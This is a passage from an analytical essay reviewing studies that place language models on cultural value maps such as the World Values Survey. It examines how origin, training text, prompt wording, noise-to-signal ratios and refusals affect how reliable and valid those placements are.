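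Two small Qwen models account for most of the gap between Chinese and other models on the secular axis. The Chinese models' average y is 1.92 and the others' is −0.29, as expected if models reflected their national origin, since East Asian countries are among the most secular on the map. Without the two small Qwen models, the gap shrinks from 2.2 units to about 0.25. Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family, is at −0.60, which makes it more traditional than GPT-4o. Although it shares a developer and a country with Qwen2.5-3B, the two are 4.8 units apart, further than GPT-4o is from Jordan on Tao and colleagues' map.

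Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, directly tested the influence of a model's country of origin, using ten Chinese and ten American models. They used 19 items from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, abortion and bribery are justifiable, and a separate questionnaire about moral values. They gave each model both questionnaires 20 times under every condition and compared the average answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

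To measure similarity, they first standardized the answers within each person and each model. This removes differences in how generously each rates everything and leaves the pattern of which actions each finds more justifiable than others. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of answers. For standardized answers, this equals the ordinary correlation, so it is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

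On both questionnaires, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey items, their similarity to Americans was higher by about 0.30, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. This comparison leaves out five models that refused to answer some of the items, including GPT-4o and Ernie-4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu.

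Four items contributed most to the models' resemblance to Americans: homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming government benefits one isn't entitled to. Only homosexuality is also on the cultural map, and there the Chinese models were slightly more permissive than the American ones, and so slightly further from Chinese public opinion. China's government requires models developed there to embed socialist values, but these models still don't share the Chinese public's views on sexual morality.

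The study compared the models with only two populations, so it doesn't show that they resemble Americans in particular. A model with Finnish or Canadian values would probably also have come out closer to Americans than to Chinese people. McIntyre (2026), in *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, reports a study by the Toronto company Transformer Lab that found leading models closer to Canadian than to American public opinion on a range of social and political questions. This fits Atari and colleagues' finding that GPT's answers correlate strongly with a country's level of development.

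The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence still. The Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so some of the models' apparent American lean can arise without any American influence. But Haslett and colleagues found that the lean was substantially stronger in all 20 models than in the Chinese averages.

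Some evidence links models' values to their national origin. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* describes an earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues (2024), in which the American models GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values and the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist ones. But the earlier study compared all four models with a single group of 30 Chinese students.

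*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions, which score national cultures on traits such as individualism and indulgence. Its two Chinese models together closely matched Chinese values, and its two American models matched American values. DeepSeek fitted less well, scoring higher on indulgence than any other model. However, the Chinese models answered in Chinese and the American models in English, so the result could come from the language of the questions as easily as from the models' origin.

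Haslett and colleagues, who varied the language separately, found that asking World Values Survey items in a population's own language raised a model's similarity to that population by 0.042. Telling the model that it came from the population's country raised it by 0.038, and having a developer there raised it by only 0.008. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) also found little sign that a model's national origin mattered, since none of its eight models aligned strongly with China although two were Chinese. It did find a difference between two models from the same laboratory. DeepSeek-V3.1 closely matched several cultures when instructed to answer as people from various countries, while DeepSeek-V3 had no strong match with or without such instructions.

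### Is the training text responsible?

Tao and colleagues suggest that the models' consistent lean towards self-expression may come from the training text, the English prompts or the values of American developers. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the training text explains it, because Chinese models lean the same way. They propose that the lean reflects the test, a set of ten questions in English, more than the training text.

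But the lean also appears with other measures. Haslett and colleagues found a related lean using 19 ethics questions, most of which are not on the map, and it persisted when they asked the questions in Chinese. Atari and colleagues found one using 262 variables. The map's ten questions may exaggerate the lean, but they are unlikely to have created it.

Chinese models could also lean the same way because of their training text. About half of the text on the web is in English, according to estimates that Haslett and colleagues cite, and developers everywhere need as much text as they can get. If Chinese and American companies train on much of the same English text, this explanation predicts that their models will have similar values. Nguyen and Ahmad's results are evidence only against the narrower claim that adding text from a culture moves a model towards that culture.

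AceGPT-7B can't test the narrower claim because it has no valid position on the map. For other evidence, Nguyen and Ahmad cite Naous and colleagues (2024), who found that Arabic models default to Western cultural framing even when prompted in Arabic. Naous and colleagues swapped the names of culturally specific things in sentences, so their finding doesn't depend on how models handle survey questions.

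The language of a question can affect a model's answer in ways that suggest the influence of the training text. Extracts from The Economist on the website Why Evolution Is True describe a study in which Hannah Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favored its government, compared with their answers in English.

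Yet the answers a model gives in a language don't necessarily match the values of the people who speak it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked one model for moral judgments in several languages and compared them with survey data from many countries. The judgments varied with the language, but the variation did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. The judgments matched the survey data best for WEIRD countries.

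Later stages of training could also push models in the same direction. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness could favor liberal answers. They also mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, which, if true, might help explain why GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are so close on The Economist's map.

These explanations all account for similarity, so they can't explain why GPT-4o-mini is 3.1 units from GPT-4o. Tunguz attributes such gaps to different choices in later training, and Tao and colleagues speculate that human feedback made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular. Neither tested their explanation. A direct test would place the same model on the map before and after each stage of training.

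The title "Godless hippies" is therefore half right as a description of AI models in general. The lean towards self-expression appears in the studies by Tao and colleagues and by Nguyen and Ahmad, and on The Economist's map, in models from developers in the United States, Europe and China. Whether models look secular depends on which ones are tested. OpenAI's models were on both sides of the global average, Nguyen and Ahmad's ten split six to four, and Grok is more traditional than nearly every country. The size of the lean towards self-expression also varies. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0.9 units further towards self-expression than the average country, and GPT-4o is 3.3 units further.

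## Are the differences between models larger than the measurement error?

On Nguyen and Ahmad's map, GPT-4o is 0.38 units to the right of Yi-6B. Whether that gap reflects a real difference between the models depends on how far each would move if someone slightly reworded the ten questions.

### Why a model's answers vary

Some of the variation is chance. Setting the temperature to zero suppresses most of it, but Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this only hides the model's uncertainty. A model that gives one option a probability of 51% and the other 49% will pick the first every time and look completely certain.

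Whether a model's answers are randomly sampled can change a study's conclusion. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small open models and compared their answers with national averages. He rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences. When Mistral-7B explained its reasoning before each answer, its distance from Americans was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 without it. On the same measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians 0.069. So with random sampling the model was about as close to Americans as Western countries are to one another, but without it the model was much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians.

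Wording also affects models' answers. Johnson found that they could depend on whether "God" was capitalized and whether "organization" was spelled with an s or a z. Researchers also choose the tone of their instructions and the format of the answers, such as the order of the options or whether the model replies with a number or with words.

Questions with correct answers seem less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very polite with very rude prompts on exam questions, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, and found small effects that were mostly not statistically significant. A model that has learned the answer to an exam question should still give it when the prompt is rude, whereas a question such as how justifiable abortion is has no correct answer to keep responses stable.

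### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad measured these effects for twelve models on the map's ten items. They wrote each of the ten opening sentences used by Tao and colleagues in three tones (standard, friendly and combative) and kept the text of the survey questions the same. Each model answered every item once under each of the thirty prompts, and ten more times under a single prompt with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random draws. That makes forty attempts for each model and item, or 4,800 in all.

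For each pair of a model and an item, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio (NSR):

NSR = (seed spread + prompt spread) / between-model spread

All three spreads are standard deviations. The seed spread measures variation across the ten repeats, the prompt spread across the answers to the thirty prompts, and the between-model spread across the models' average answers to the item.

Phi3-Mini's answers on homosexuality had a seed spread of 1.40 and a prompt spread of 1.51, while the between-model spread was 2.16. The ratio is (1.40 + 1.51) / 2.16 = 1.35. (Nguyen and Ahmad's text lists Phi3-Mini among the models that always answered 10 on this item, but these figures from their full table show that it didn't.)

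Adding the two spreads overstates the noise. If chance and wording affect an answer independently, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is the square root of 1.40² + 1.51², or 2.06. The ratio is then 0.95, and Phi3-Mini passes the test it failed before. Nguyen and Ahmad mention this alternative but choose simple addition as a strict upper bound.

By their formula, 49 of the 117 valid pairs (42%) have a ratio above 1, and the median ratio is 0.87. If the noise terms combine as independent quantities, the ratio calculated from their published figures is above 1 for 37 pairs (32%).

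| Model | Median NSR | Items above 1 | Items above 1 if the noise is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 | 3 |
| Phi3-Mini | 0.99 | 5 of 10 | 3 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.10 | 5 of 10 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 | 3 |
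| Llama3.1-8B | 1.34 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 7 of 10 | 6 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 | 8 |

Some models' positions on the map are much more reliable than others. Qwen2.5-3B, the most secular model, gave the same answer at every usable attempt on seven of the ten items, so its extreme position isn't due to random sampling. Yi-6B is the noisiest of the twelve, so another set of prompts might not have put it so close to Tao and colleagues' GPT.

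Size and price don't predict reliability either. GPT-4o was much noisier than the smaller GPT-4o-mini under the same procedure. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that larger models may vary their wording more, and that the study's software might record these variations as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

The median ratio also varies by item, from 0.00 for the autonomy index to 1.38 for abortion. The highest ratio, 5.56, is for AceGPT-7B on abortion and is based on only 14 usable answers out of 40.

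Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. These two models are 5.8 units apart under the standard prompts and would still be more than two units apart whatever the tone, so tone can't account for every gap between models.

### What a ratio of 1 means

Reliability falls gradually as the ratio of noise to true differences rises, with no abrupt change at 1, which Nguyen and Ahmad treat as the point beyond which the instrument fails. Suppose the noise and the true differences between models both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, so the ratio is 1. One answer from each of two randomly chosen models then puts them in the right order 75% of the time. With twice as much noise, this falls to about 65%. A single answer from each model is poor evidence in both cases, but it is better than chance.

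A model's position on the map is also based on more than one answer per item. Averaging ten independent wordings divides the error by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. A ratio of 1 for single answers then falls to 0.32, and the averages put two models in the right order about 90% of the time. So a high ratio on an item doesn't show that a model's position is equally unreliable.

But the ten wordings behind each dot share one tone, so they aren't independent. If half of the variance between wordings comes from tone and half from the choice of phrase, averaging ten phrases in one tone divides only the phrase half by ten. The error is then √(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.74 times that of a single wording, instead of the 0.32 times expected from ten independent wordings. Adding more phrases in the same tone would barely help. Spreading thirty prompts over three tones, as Nguyen and Ahmad did, would reduce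 the error to 0.43 times that of a single wording if the tones were a random sample of those that researchers might use.

Messing points out that repeating one part of a measurement doesn't reduce the error from another part. In his tests on safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included every source of variation.

### What the ratio can't tell apart

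The ratio's denominator, the standard deviation between models, depends on which models the researchers include. Suppose five models' average answers to an item are 8, 8, 9, 10 and 10, which gives a standard deviation of 1. If the noise for each model is 1.5, each has a ratio of 1.5. If a sixth model that answers 3 is added, the standard deviation rises to 2.6 and the ratio of the original five falls to 0.58, although their answers are as noisy as before and no easier to tell apart.

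A high ratio can also mean that the models agree. If a very precise instrument measures each model to within 0.1 points, and the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, the ratio is 2. A crude instrument with an error of 2 points gives the same ratio when the standard deviation is 1 point. The precise measurements show that the models are nearly identical, but the crude ones are too noisy to show much. The ratio therefore needs to be read alongside the size of the noise in scale points. A test of whether models are the same would also have to set in advance the largest difference that counts as no difference.

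Some of the variation treated as noise in the ratio doesn't affect comparisons between models. Friendly and combative prompts both tended to move Nguyen and Ahmad's models towards self-expression and secular values, and the combative prompts moved them by an average of 0.51 units on the secular axis. If every model moved by the same amount, the distances between models would stay the same, so the shift would be harmless in a study of whether models differ. It would be a serious error in a study of which country a model resembles, because the people surveyed never saw those prompts and the models' distances from countries would therefore change.

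The question probably also changes across the three tones. Friendly prompts add phrases such as "share your honest thoughts", and combative ones ask for a "true answer" or a "candid response". A model could reasonably take these as a request for its own view instead of the average person's. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the task constant before the differences between them count as error. By that standard, part of the tone effect may be a sensible response to a different question.

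The figures for commercial models have further problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a seed spread of zero on every item because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and Nguyen and Ahmad ran the model deterministically. This may understate its random variation, since the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 gave varying answers when Pourdavood repeated questions. For the two GPT models, the error may be overstated. They answered the thirty prompts at their default temperature, so the prompt spread already includes some random variation, and adding the seed spread counts it twice.

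Claude's only ratio above 1 is on post-materialism, and that figure is questionable. Thirty scores between 1 and 3 cannot have a standard deviation above 1.02, yet the table gives 1.04 for Claude and 1.14 for GPT-4o. Nguyen and Ahmad may not have scored this item on the usual three-point index.

### An item can look reliable while a model keeps changing its answer

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality under 25 of 29 rewordings, but its ratio on this item is only 0.57, which is also the median across the models. The ratio can be low despite frequent changes because it depends on their size, whereas the count gives a change from 8 to 9 the same weight as a change from 8 to 2. Claude's answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 points, and dividing this by the between-model spread of 2.16 gives the ratio of 0.57.

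The count also depends on the answer chosen as the reference, which was Claude's reply to the first standard prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad call it the most common answer, but it can't have been. If it were, no answer would have occurred more than five times in thirty, and the standard deviation would have been at least 1.7. So Claude's first reply was unusual, and many of the 25 answers counted as changes must match one another.

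This instability hardly matters for the map, because a one-point change in the answer on homosexuality moves a model by about 0.2 units. It matters more to someone comparing Claude's permissiveness with that of a model whose answer is one point higher.

### Refusal depends on the measurement

A refusal gives no value to average, so Nguyen and Ahmad treat the spread as undefined rather than zero, which would make a model that never answers look perfectly reliable. Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B therefore have fewer than ten items in the table.

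These refusals are less absolute than they seem, because at temperature zero a model that is only somewhat more likely to refuse than to answer refuses every time. Llama3.1-8B always refused the homosexuality item at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it answered a wording it had previously refused three times out of ten. AceGPT-7B likewise gave five usable answers out of ten on national pride. Only Llama's refusal on abortion held throughout.

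The questionnaire affects refusals too. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) asked eight models about outcomes such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, using five instruments with different prompt formats. The share of usable replies was 71.9% when models had to state how much of one outcome they would trade for another, and 92.3% when they rated outcomes on a scale described in words. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable replies for the main analysis.

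Missing answers can bias a comparison in either direction. If the models that refuse hold unusual views, leaving them out makes models look more alike than they are. Models can also look more different than they are, if some refuse questions on which they would have agreed with the others. Nguyen and Ahmad note that the missing answers concern some of the most contested questions on the map, which are also among those that separate countries most.

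### Do cultural positions hold up at all?

A year before Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey-based comparisons of models with cultures assume three things: that a model's answers stay the same when the presentation changes trivially (stability), that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others (extrapolability), and that prompts can make a model answer like people from a given culture (steerability). Khan and colleagues tested these assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

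The benchmark tested stability with 180 four-option opinion questions. It reversed the order of the options, and separately asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the averages of 15 countries. A researcher who reversed the options could therefore match a model to a different country. The benchmark compares these shifts with differences between countries, so it doesn't show whether the shifts also exceed the differences between models.

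Khan and colleagues then had the models judge job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. The researchers varied the rating format, the number of points on the rating scale, the role given to the model and whether it had to explain itself. They tested each of these four changes on six cultural dimensions, and 14 of the 24 tests found a statistically significant effect. Asking for reasons shifted the preference between short-term and long-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the number of points on the rating scale never had an effect above 0.09. Some of the changes were substantive, since a hiring manager and a job applicant might reasonably look for different things in a letter.

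One test of extrapolation grouped 65 countries by six cultural dimensions and checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance, both for human survey data and for models answering as people from those countries, so the problem isn't specific to AI. We can infer little about a country's other values from its position on one dimension, and the same caution applies to a model's values.

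To test steerability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer as typical people from 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human averages as those averages were from one another. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Tao and colleagues got much better results when they told GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian. The difference may come from the measure, since Tao and colleagues compared positions on the map, where errors on individual questions can cancel out. Khan and colleagues compared answers question by question. They also compared single models with averages of many people, and most individual humans would be far from those averages too.

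The answer options alone can make a preference appear. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whose life it would rather save, for every pair of 11 countries. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included one. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the forced choice created the apparent bias. But a neutral option can also conceal a weak preference, so the five-point result doesn't prove that GPT-4o has none.

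### Which answers are stable?

Other studies have found steadier answers, often with newer models or with scores that combine several questions. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, asking each question ten times. Scores varied less between repeats of the same model than between models, and less between models than between people.

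Paraphrasing all 18 items changed the scores by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The original and paraphrased scores correlated at 0.99 across four scales combined. Every model scored highest on the same scale, so part of this correlation reflects differences between the scales and would appear even if the models were identical. Each score also averages at least five items, which reduces noise.

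Lopez-Sola and colleagues found a smaller margin on a second survey, with 42 questions about human nature, morality and reality. Two attempts by the same model produced different choices 13% of the time, compared with 22% for two different models. Claude Opus 5's choices differed between attempts 5% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's differed 21% of the time, almost as often as the choices of two different models.

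Claude Opus 5 was the least stable model in another test. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20, and measured the sure amount at which each model switched between the two options. Over repeated runs, the standard deviation of this switching point was 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. (Mikaelson and colleagues call Claude the most stable of the four in the paper's text, but larger numbers on their measure mean less stability.) Showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved Claude's switching point by 1.46 tokens and didn't change those of the other three models.

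A model's stability therefore depends on the question. Mikaelson and colleagues think that recent models are stable on gambles because they calculate the expected winnings, which don't change with the wording of the offer. This also makes the models alike, since all that do the calculation switch at the same point. In realistic scenarios that left open whether to maximize a quantity or show restraint, the models' choices again varied with the prompt. Most of the map's questions are closer to those scenarios than to a gamble with known odds.

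Training also affects how much a model's answers vary. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers from each model to short descriptions of people and situations. Models trained to follow instructions varied less than human respondents, while base models, which lack this training, varied much more and often gave invalid answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) found that later training also made small open models more consistent in which values they put first across repeated long answers to the same dilemma.

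Translation can matter less than rewording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten American and Chinese models reported in English and in Chinese. Each model's reports in the two languages correlated at 0.954 or higher. The paper also found that rewording had a moderate effect on these self-reports and very little effect on decisions in which the models had to apply a given value.

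### Reliable answers can still be invalid

All of these experiments are about reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A reliable measurement may still not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what it is supposed to. For example, a model that always picked the first option would have a noise-to-signal ratio of zero on every item, but its position on the map would reflect only the order in which the survey lists its options. Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't detect this with their ratio because they never changed that order, whereas Khan and colleagues could because they reversed the options.

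The same gap appears when models stand in for human respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 models answer a survey 20 times as each of the same 30 invented people. It measured how much of the variation in answers came from lasting differences between the invented people rather than from changes between repeats. On this measure, 23 of the models matched or exceeded the published figure for real people who take a survey twice. These models played the invented people consistently, but real people of the same description might still answer differently.

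Valid instruments for the same thing should agree, and in Hung's study they mostly didn't. Among the five models with enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the instrument. In simulated data with no instrument effect, that share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. Hung estimates that a researcher would need about 38 instruments to rank a model's preferences with a reliability of 0.80.

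## Are models outside the human range, or only outside the range of country averages?

On 31 of the 47 items with more than one usable answer, Claude Sonnet 4's position was outside the range of all 90 country averages. Random variation can't explain this, because Claude gave the same answer on nearly every repeat. Pourdavood calls the result "beyond-human extremity" and describes Claude as occupying "positions that no human population holds". The second description is right if a population's position means its average. But "beyond-human" suggests that Claude is more extreme than any individual person, and a comparison with country averages can't show that.

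### The same pattern as Germany, but more extreme

Pourdavood chose his 55 items from 353, giving priority to those on which countries disagree most. Claude answered 52 of the 55 at least once, and its answers correlated most strongly with the averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya came last, below 0.3. The order near the top is uncertain because, with 52 items, the 95% confidence interval is 0.77 to 0.92 for Germany and 0.63 to 0.86 for the United States.

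Claude's answers can correlate most strongly with Germany's and still fall outside the range of country averages, because a correlation measures the pattern of answers, not how extreme they are. If a country averages 4, 5 and 7 on three ten-point items, a respondent who answers 2, 4 and 8 correlates perfectly with it, even though each answer is further from the middle of the scale than the country's average.

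The size of the correlations may also be misleading. The items have scales of different lengths, and Pourdavood doesn't say whether he converted them to a common scale. If he didn't, even a respondent who chose the middle of every scale would correlate positively with most countries, because the middle of a ten-point scale is a larger number than the middle of a two-point scale. The same problem could inflate the 0.96 correlation he found between Sonnet's answers and those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company. The two models' answers differed by 0.41 scale points on average, and Haiku also chose the ends of the scales on the same items.

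Claude looks much less extreme when Pourdavood combines the items into approximate versions of the cultural map's two axes. Its self-expression score is 1.881, just above Denmark's 1.869, and its secular score is within the range of Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad placed a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, well inside the range of countries on the self-expression axis, but they used prompts about an average human being.

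### One answer against an average

On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude's answer of 10, the top of the scale, is above every country average, because an average can be 10 only if everyone answers 10. Individual people often give that answer. The World Values Survey (2023) recorded it from three quarters of those who answered the question in the Netherlands and just over half in Andorra. The table also covers Northern Ireland, the United States, and New Zealand, with the New Zealand data taken from a file released later (World Values Survey, 2024). The percentages exclude people who gave no valid answer and aren't weighted to match the population.

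| Country | Year | Answered 10 (always justifiable) | Answered 1 (never justifiable) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022 | 75% | 3% | 9.0 |
| Andorra | 2018 | 53% | 6% | 8.0 |
| New Zealand | 2019–2020 | 47% | 13% | 7.3 |
| Northern Ireland | 2022 | 37% | 18% | 6.6 |
| United States | 2017 | 35% | 17% | 6.5 |

In all five countries, 10 was the most common answer. The Dutch average is about as high as any in Pourdavood's data, but it would have been only 9.7 even if everyone except the 3% who answered 1 had answered 10. In the World Values Survey's Northern Irish sample, about one person in six answered 1, so the average of 6.6 combines two large groups with opposite views.

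These are fairly permissive countries, and Claude's answer is rare elsewhere. In the country with the lowest average, 1.12, at most 1.3% of people can have answered 10, because a larger share would raise the average above 1.12 even if everyone else answered 1.

The mismatch between one answer and an average is worst on questions with two options. Pourdavood counts Claude as outside the human range for not objecting to drug addicts as neighbors, an answer that scores 2 where the other option scores 1. The country averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, and an average of 1.64 means that 64% of the people in that country gave the same answer as Claude. A score of 1 is also outside the range of averages, so everyone who answers this question would count as outside the human range. The study has eight items about neighbors, and Claude chose the most tolerant answer on all of them, so the two-option format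 could account for up to about a quarter of the 31 extreme items.

Ordinary people often fall outside the range of country averages on the longer scales too. The table below uses the Dutch data for four ten-point items on which Claude is outside that range.

| Is it justifiable? | Claude's answer | Range of country averages | Dutch people who gave Claude's answer | Dutch people outside the range |
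|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 10 | 1.12–9.02 | 75% | 78% |
| Sex before marriage | 10 | 1.12–8.83 | 64% | 76% |
| Parents beating children | 1 | 1.23–6.01 | 68% | 68% |
| Death penalty | 1 | 1.67–7.18 | 42% | 51% |

Claude is outside the range of country averages on all four items, and the average Dutch respondent is outside it on about 2.7. On each item, most Dutch respondents are outside the range, so being outside it does not make a respondent "beyond human".

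Pourdavood tested whether Claude's positions were reliably outside the range by resampling its five answers to each item. The confidence interval had zero width where all five answers were identical, but these intervals don't account for how much people within a country differ. He acknowledges that the ends of the scales may make Claude look more extreme than it is, and that Claude may lack the ambivalence that leads people to moderate their answers.

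Answers at the end of the scale don't explain every case. On income equality, Claude answered 2 while the lowest country average was 4.37, the widest gap among the ten items the paper lists. Claude's answer is clearly unusual compared with country averages, but a person can easily be more than two points away from a national average.

### How many people give all the extreme answers?

Few people may share all of Claude's answers, even if each answer is common. If Dutch people's answers to the four questions in the table were unrelated, 13% of them would agree with Claude on all four (0.75 × 0.64 × 0.68 × 0.42). The share is higher if the answers tend to go together, as permissive views on homosexuality and sex before marriage probably do, but it can't exceed 42%, the share who agree with Claude on the death penalty.

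With 31 items, the share of people who match Claude on every item depends almost entirely on how closely the answers are related. Suppose that 80% of people share each of Claude's answers. If the answers were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would share all 31, or one in eight million if only 60% shared each answer. If the same people shared every answer, the proportion sharing all 31 would stay at 80% or 60%. We can't tell from the totals for separate questions which case is closer to the truth.

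The survey's individual records could show whether Claude is outside the human range. A researcher could count how many of each respondent's 47 answers lie outside the range of country averages, and compare those counts with Claude's 31. The researcher could also measure how far Claude's whole set of answers is from the most similar person's, and check whether people are usually that far from their own nearest match. Pourdavood found that Claude was far from even the most similar countries when he grouped complete sets of answers. But that analysis again compared one respondent with averages, and an individual German might also be far from Germany's average.

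Another of his measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, comes closer to comparing Claude with people. It compares two full distributions of answers and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. When Claude always gives the same answer to an item, the divergence depends only on the share of a country's people who also give it. On the homosexuality item, that share is 75% in the Netherlands, which gives a divergence of 0.14, and 35% in the United States, which gives 0.44. This measure ranked the countries almost as the correlations did (the two rankings correlated at 0.94), so the countries whose pattern of answers resembles Claude's are mostly also those where more people choose the same options as Claude.

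### Why compare a model with a country at all?

A defender of Pourdavood's comparison could reply that millions of people consult Claude, and if they all get the same view, its influence is more like that of a unanimous society than that of a single respondent. No surveyed country is unanimous about homosexuality, so a model that always favors one end of the scale would be something new even if most Dutch people agree with it.

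That argument depends on what Claude tells its users, which Pourdavood also examined. He rewrote each survey item as a request for advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay, and had another instance of Claude use the original survey scale to rate the position each reply implied. Adding that the user was writing from one of twelve countries barely changed these positions. The average effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and three quarters of the comparisons with a country's survey data showed no change. When the position did change, it moved towards the country's values 60% of the time.

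The rater's scores for Claude's advice were less extreme than Claude's survey answers. On ten-point scales, the rater never gave a score above 9, so the advice on homosexuality falls just inside the range of country averages. Pourdavood suspects that the rater avoided the ends of the scale. If so, the rating explains at least part of the difference between the advice and the survey answers.

Pourdavood attributes the extreme answers to Claude's constitution, the written principles on which Anthropic trains it. An instruction to choose the least discriminatory response favors the most tolerant answer on a scale. He adds that this explanation would be less likely if models trained in other ways were just as extreme. Some are, at least on homosexuality, where GPT-4o and Mistral-7B always answered 10 in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. One item can't rule out an effect of the constitution, but models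 can evidently reach the end of this scale without it.

### Ten models and 50,116 Europeans

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, avoided the mismatch by comparing models directly with individuals. They used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Its questions cover subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values. The researchers put them to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. They then scored the agreement between one person and one model on one question:

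alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

If a person answers 2 and a model answers 4 on a five-option question, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's alignment with a model is their average score over the 45 questions that all ten models answered, and a model's overall score is the average of these alignments over all the people. Because the formula divides by the number of options, answers at opposite ends of a five-option scale still score 0.2.

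The overall scores fall into two groups. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.75, while Mistral Large, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored close to 0.70. The two GPT models, the two DeepSeek models and two versions of Mistral Medium 3.5 scored between 0.58 and 0.61.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers match more people's views, because the formula rewards answers near the human median, and few people may hold that middle view on a divisive question. Raising an answer by one point moves it one point closer to everyone who answered higher and one point further from everyone else, so the score improves as long as more than half of the people answered higher. The best possible answer is therefore the median.

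In the World Values Survey's data, the median American answer on homosexuality is 7, which only 4% of respondents chose. Under Wightman and colleagues' formula, a model that answered 7 would score 0.70 with Americans, while a model that answered 10 would score 0.65, although 35% of Americans gave that answer. In the Netherlands, where the median is 10, an answer of 10 would score 0.90 and an answer of 7 would score 0.72. So a model that hedges scores higher where people are divided, but lower where most of them agree on an extreme answer.

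Hedging, or favoring middle answers, could alone produce a gap as large as the one between the ten models. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle scores 0.76, and one that always picks either end scores 0.60. Wightman and colleagues report that some models favor middle answers, naming Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7 in the main text but Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6 in the appendix. These are the three highest-scoring models in the study, so their scores may partly reflect hedging.

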